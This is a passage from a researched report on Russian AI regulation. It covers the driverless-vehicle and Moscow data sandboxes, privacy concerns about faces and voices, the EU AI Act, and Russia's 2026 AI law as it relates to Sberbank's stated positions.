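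Another regime put driverless lorries on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, with the lorry maker KAMAZ and the retailers Magnit and X5 among the participants. In November 2025 the government extended the trial until 2028, added three regions and allowed lorries to travel with nobody in the cab from 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Pilot Project for Using Unmanned Trucks on Public Roads Extended Until 2028* (2025). The trial started in 2022, so the extension exceeds the original four-year maximum, and apparently either the government has avoided the limit or parliament has relaxed it.

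Moscow also has a driverless tram. In an October 2025 presentation, the Moscow Metro credits an experimental regime for driverless transport with making it possible. City testing began in May 2024 with a driver on board and no passengers. Regular passenger trips started in September 2025, and the tram had covered more than 15,000 kilometres by the time of the presentation. A sandbox is supposed to work this way, with human control reduced in stages as evidence builds up, although the figures come from the operator.

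Sandboxes are meant to end in permanent rules, but there has been less progress on that. In 2025, three years after the first road regimes began, officials were still working on a general law for highly automated vehicles. Extending the trials keeps the vehicles on the road, but it also prolongs the advantage of companies already taking part. Neither Neznamov's group nor Buryaga's describes a Russian regime for bank lending, and Sberbank seems not to have needed one to automate nearly all its decisions about individual customers. A sandbox helps most where the old rules were written for a human, such as a driver at the wheel, because companies can already automate decisions that the law never required a person to make.

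In official surveys, the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, according to Neznamov and colleagues. The experimental regimes may have contributed, but they cannot explain much of the fall, because few existed in those years and most were for vehicles. Most developers also seem to have had bigger problems than regulation, even in 2021.

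### What happened when the Moscow term ended

The original five-year term ended on 1 July 2025, but parliament had already kept the most valuable part of the experiment in August 2024, when it amended the Moscow law to let the city build regional datasets from anonymised personal data. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) explains that local data holders can send facial images and voice recordings to the city's information system without first getting people's consent. Most of the changes took effect on 1 September 2025.

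At federal level, the same 2024 law allows the digital development ministry to require organisations to anonymise personal data and upload it to a state system. Approved users can work with the data only inside that system. This gives the state tighter control than the 2020 arrangement, under which participants held the data themselves, and makes developers more dependent on officials for access. It is unclear what happened to the data companies held when the Moscow term ended, or whether they had to destroy it.

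Clifford Chance had expected the Moscow law to become the basis for national AI regulation. Parliament passed a national AI law in July 2026 (Interfax, *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies*, 2026), but without a published evaluation it is hard to say what, if anything, lawmakers took from Moscow.

### The privacy objections

Many Muscovites were uneasy about the data provisions from the start. The law firm Gowling WLG complained in *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* that the 2020 law did not settle how the city would protect residents' privacy and erase their data, or who would be liable if anonymisation failed. It also doubted that the duty to keep data in Moscow made sense when companies routinely use cloud storage. Both the city government and the companies would be able to use the data, so residents had to trust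 both.

Video surveillance caused particular concern. One bill would have postponed the law until July 2025, when the experiment was due to end. Its explanatory note described public worries about tracking and facial recognition as serious and legitimate. The bill drew negative comments at its first reading, and the experiment went ahead.

Supporters could answer that the law covered only anonymised data, restricted the data to registered participants and required companies that left the regime to destroy it. Bankovskiy and colleagues also expected the experiment to improve Russia's law on personal data, which they thought took no account of new technology. These replies are reasonable for a table of ages and diagnoses, though even there a rare illness may identify someone. They are much weaker for camera footage, because a recognisable face identifies a person without a name.

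The 2024 amendments made this problem more pressing by expressly including faces and voices. As a safeguard, they require the data holder to notify people and leave out anyone who objects, but a notice is easy to miss, and silence then counts as permission. The law also forbids using regional datasets where this could harm people's life, health or legitimate interests, but the ban helps only if somebody checks how the data is used.

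In *Legal regulation of the processing and use of faces and voices*, Olifirenko (2025) argues that a model trained on anonymised faces and voices may still reveal whose they were. Existing law has no category for such models, so a developer could follow every rule on the data and still release a model that reveals the identities of the people in it. Olifirenko proposes a compulsory check of each trained model before use and a fixed list of purposes for which developers may train models on such data.

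## How do the EU's AI Act and Russia's 2026 AI law compare with what Gref wants?

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the kind of lending software that Sberbank relies on. Russia's 2026 AI law sets none for such software and mainly offers support to companies that develop large Russian models. It is therefore much closer to what Gref appears to want, but it also lets the government decide where only Russian models may be used, which is far from self-regulation.

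### How the EU AI Act works

The EU adopted the act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and those bans have applied since February 2025. It classes other uses as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. A rejected loan applicant can ask the bank to explain what part AI played in the decision. The act adds no new duties for most everyday software, such as spam filters.

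If Sberbank lent in the EU, the software behind nearly all its lending decisions about individuals would count as high-risk. Its software for corporate loans probably would not, because the category covers only software that assesses the creditworthiness of people.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Sberbank would have at least the basic duties if it offered GigaChat in the EU.

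Fines for banned uses can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the limit is 3% or €15 million. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to that same 3% or €15 million limit.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 too, but the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Opponents of early law can fairly cite this as a case of legislators promising rules before anyone knew how to apply them. But the delay leaves the main duties in place, and the act requires every member state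 to set up a regulatory sandbox, so the EU uses experiments alongside binding law rather than in place of it.

### What Sberbank's leaders and lawyers have said about foreign rules

Gref has made no recorded remark about the EU AI Act or about Western AI regulation in general. He had an opportunity on 17 July 2026, when he addressed the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, on the day it approved the 2026 AI law. Коммерсантъ's *Я ему про Anthropic, а он мне про Palantir* (2026) summarises the speech as an optimistic account of AI spreading into every part of life, with remarks on competition between countries and the risks of autonomous military AI. The senators talked more about the technology's flaws, including the possibility of it committing war crimes. They seem to have been warier than Gref, but the law they approved has no specific penalties.

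Gref's deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, has been much more direct. On 12 December 2024, a day after Gref said at AI Journey that the risks of AI must be acknowledged, Vedyakhin said that both the EU and China were putting too many obstacles in developers' way. He was confident that Russia could climb the international rankings by 2030 through its own technology and "supportive regulation in the field of generative AI", Brussels Signal reported.

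Sberbank's own lawyers are more measured. In 2025, when Russia still had no general AI law, Neznamov and colleagues wrote that the country had chosen not to follow the EU's "universal" act. They call the Russian approach a hybrid of statutes, ethical codes and technical standards. Some of it was already binding. Since 2023, for example, websites that recommend content by algorithm have had to disclose this. The lawyers also call the Russian model "horizontal", meaning that it covers all sectors, though the term is usually applied to the EU act. The real difference in 2025 was that the EU had one broad law with large fines, while Russia had a collection of narrower rules. Their article gives no figures showing that the EU act has slowed European developers, so it doesn't provide the evidence needed to support Vedyakhin's claim.

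### Do heavy rules decide who leads?

Vedyakhin's claim is easier to test because it includes China, which Gref said in June 2026 was ahead of Russia, mainly because Russia lacked computing capacity. If both men are right, China is ahead despite having more obstacles. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo, reports that Russian businesses often build their products on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so they depend on technology developed under the rules that Vedyakhin criticised.

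China might be even further ahead with lighter rules. It also has far more money, engineers and chips than Russia, and these advantages evidently outweigh any slowdown its rules cause.

The timing weakens the claim about Europe, because none of the act's bans or duties yet applied when Vedyakhin spoke. Investors may have stayed away because they expected them, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effects of Europe's other difficulties, such as expensive energy and a smaller supply of venture capital.

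Sanctions explain Russia's position better than any AI law does. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Vedyakhin said in the same interview that Western sanctions "were aimed at limiting Russia's computing power" and that the country was trying to make up the shortage with talented scientists and engineers. Talented engineers can make a model more efficient, but a developer still needs chips to train it and serve millions of users.

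Heavy regulation could still matter where countries have similar resources. A small company that spends its first year on paperwork may lose to a foreign rival that does not. But in the official surveys that Sberbank's lawyers cite, most Russian developers did not see regulation as a major obstacle.

By November 2025 Vedyakhin was describing the race differently. He told Reuters that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club", and that Russia was one of seven with home-grown AI (*New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*, 2025). If the goal is for a country to have its own model, the state has reason to do more than leave developers alone. It can pay for models, supply data for them and find them customers, and the 2026 AI law either does these things or allows the government to do them.

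### From the March draft to the July law

Russia's law began closer to the EU's. On 18 March 2026 the digital development ministry published a draft covering AI systems in Russia from development through introduction to use, as BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) explains. Alexander Zhuravlev, a lawyer who was helping to prepare the rules, told Коммерсантъ in May that regulators may have wanted to move the industry from voluntary ethics into law. That would have clearly departed from the self-regulation Gref seems to prefer.

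Lawyers as well as companies objected to the draft. The presidential council on civil legislation said that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. By late June the government had cut the text to 13 articles and shifted its focus to supporting large Russian developers (www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, 2026). The lower house then passed the bill in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July, according to the technology news site CNews in *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект* (2026). After Putin signed it, the law was officially published on 26 July (Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

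| Subject | March draft | Law adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in general | Large models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Models for the state | "Trusted models" that the security services check | "Sovereign" and "national" models |
| Foreign AI | A ban on cross-border AI solutions | No general ban, but the government may reserve some uses for Russian models |
| Liability | Rules dividing responsibility | A general clause, with no specific penalties yet |
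| Labels on AI-made content | Compulsory | Optional for the user |

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a billion is a low threshold for a language model. GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek are all well above it. Denuo notes that traditional machine learning and highly specialised systems fall outside the Russian law. The law therefore doesn't protect a rejected loan applicant unless the bank's lending software runs on a large model, whereas the EU act specifically protects such applicants.

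### What the law requires of large models

The duties on large models, which start on 1 March 2027, are modest. A company that offers such a model must let users add an AI label to the images, audio or video they make with it. It must also tell users who owns the results. Online platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people label AI content when they post it. Violators will be liable under the law, but the authorities have not yet set any penalties, according to the law firm sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

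Developers of sovereign and national models must also take security measures, write operating rules that cover updates and retirement, and document the model's main features and limits. These duties resemble some of the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, but the Russian law does not specify the security measures, and the published summaries include no duty to report serious incidents.

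Russia's law has light safety requirements, but it could restrict content quite heavily. Unlike the EU act, it requires sovereign and national models to conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the government will decide how to check this. Developers can test for crashes or wrong answers, but they may have trouble predicting what an official will consider a breach of those values.

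### What "sovereign" and "national" models gain

The Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control the developer of either kind of model, through more than 50% of the voting rights. Sberbank is majority state-owned, so it should easily meet this requirement. Both kinds of model must also process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.

A sovereign model must be Russian throughout, and its developer must be able to repeat its entire development, including training. A national model may use foreign components, even another large model, if they carry an open licence. A start-up could therefore adapt a Chinese open model and apply for national status, though CNews reported in *Власти определились, какие ИИ-модели будут считать национальными* (2026) that far from all AI companies would qualify.

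Holders of the status are eligible for state support and access to government data. They may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo assumes they will not have to pay. EU law also lets commercial developers analyse works they can lawfully access, but owners can opt out. The Russian exception does not cover personal data, so a developer that collects public web pages still needs a legal basis for using the names and personal details in them.

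The largest potential benefit is a guaranteed market. The government can name sectors where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Dmitry Grigorenko's office said in June that it planned to introduce them first in important parts of critical infrastructure, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if they process and store data in Russia.

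### The decrees still to come

Much of the law depends on decrees that the government has not yet adopted. The digital development ministry was preparing six in October and published a package for public comment on 27 November. Under these drafts, the developer of a national model must control its essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, even if this changes what it does. Developers of both kinds would get access to state data other than personal information and legally protected secrets, and could request datasets that officials had not yet compiled. The ministry wants the main provisions to take effect on 1 March 2027, according to ПРАЙМ.

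The government must also decide how to register models, check their values and choose the reserved sectors. Until it does, a company considering building on a foreign model cannot know whether some of its customers will later have to stop using it.

Stricter rules on safety look unlikely for now. Grigorenko told Vesti in September that no second package of AI measures was under discussion and that the country would spend several years learning to apply the framework law. In October a group of experts published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI, which would create a register of trusted systems and require people to review significant automated decisions. This could help the rejected loan applicant, depending on what counts as "significant". Rossiyskaya Gazeta warned that such requirements might also strengthen the largest companies, which can afford the tests and lawyers.

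### Did Gref and Sberbank get what they asked for?

In his recorded statements, Gref doesn't ask for any particular clause in Russia's law, so it can only be compared with his general position. The law fits that position because it lets companies decide how far to trust AI in their own work. It also gives developers a formal role in drafting ethical rules and proposing state policy, according to the law firm Firm.One in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026). This gives self-regulation a place in the law, although the state can ignore the proposals.

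Sberbank's other representatives were more specific. Vedyakhin wanted freedom to experiment, supportive rules for generative AI and a Russian language model, and the law largely provides these. Neznamov and colleagues said progress on large models depends on better access to training data and clear limits on developers' responsibility. The bank should get better access to data, but the law does not set those limits. The March draft would have protected the owner of an AI service when a user broke the law with it, but this protection was removed with the rest of the liability rules. If a fraudster uses GigaChat to write scam messages, a court will have to determine Sberbank's responsibility under general law.

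The final text is perhaps closest to the limited law that Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, said in May she could accept. The digital development ministry says it wrote the November decrees with industry representatives. It is unclear whether Sberbank was among them, or how much it influenced the June rewrite.

This law could not give Gref or Sberbank more computing power, and parts of it may worsen the shortage. The developer of a sovereign model must be able to repeat its training, and every approved model must run in Russian-owned data centres, so demand for scarce chips inside Russia will probably rise. Sberbank can afford to meet these requirements more easily than a start-up can.

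### Light regulation or protection for incumbents?

Supporters of the law have a good case that it is light. It exempts small models, sets no specific penalties and allows foreign open-source components. Companies that do not want the special status can ignore most of the duties attached to it. Grigorenko told Вести that the law "introduces no bans", and most users of foreign models can keep using them as before.

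Competitors have reason to see it as protection. The state reserves its support and the copyright exception for models that few companies can afford to build, and it may reserve customers for them as well. Grigorenko's assurance about bans will be hard to maintain in any sector where the government requires a Russian model, since a hospital or power company there would have to give up a foreign one even if it worked better. Firm.One thinks the high cost of entry and the state's help could lead the competition authority to treat developers of these models as dominant companies. They could then face action for abuses such as refusing rivals access to data without good reason.

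Both descriptions are accurate, because the law is light on developers that want to release a product and protective against rivals that want to sell a foreign one. Governments often protect a young industry until it can compete, and sanctions give Russia a stronger reason than most, since a foreign supplier could suddenly withdraw its model. But Sberbank can already pay for its own research. The case for protection would be more convincing if the law set a time limit on the reserved markets or required Russian models to match foreign ones on quality, though the published summaries mention neither.
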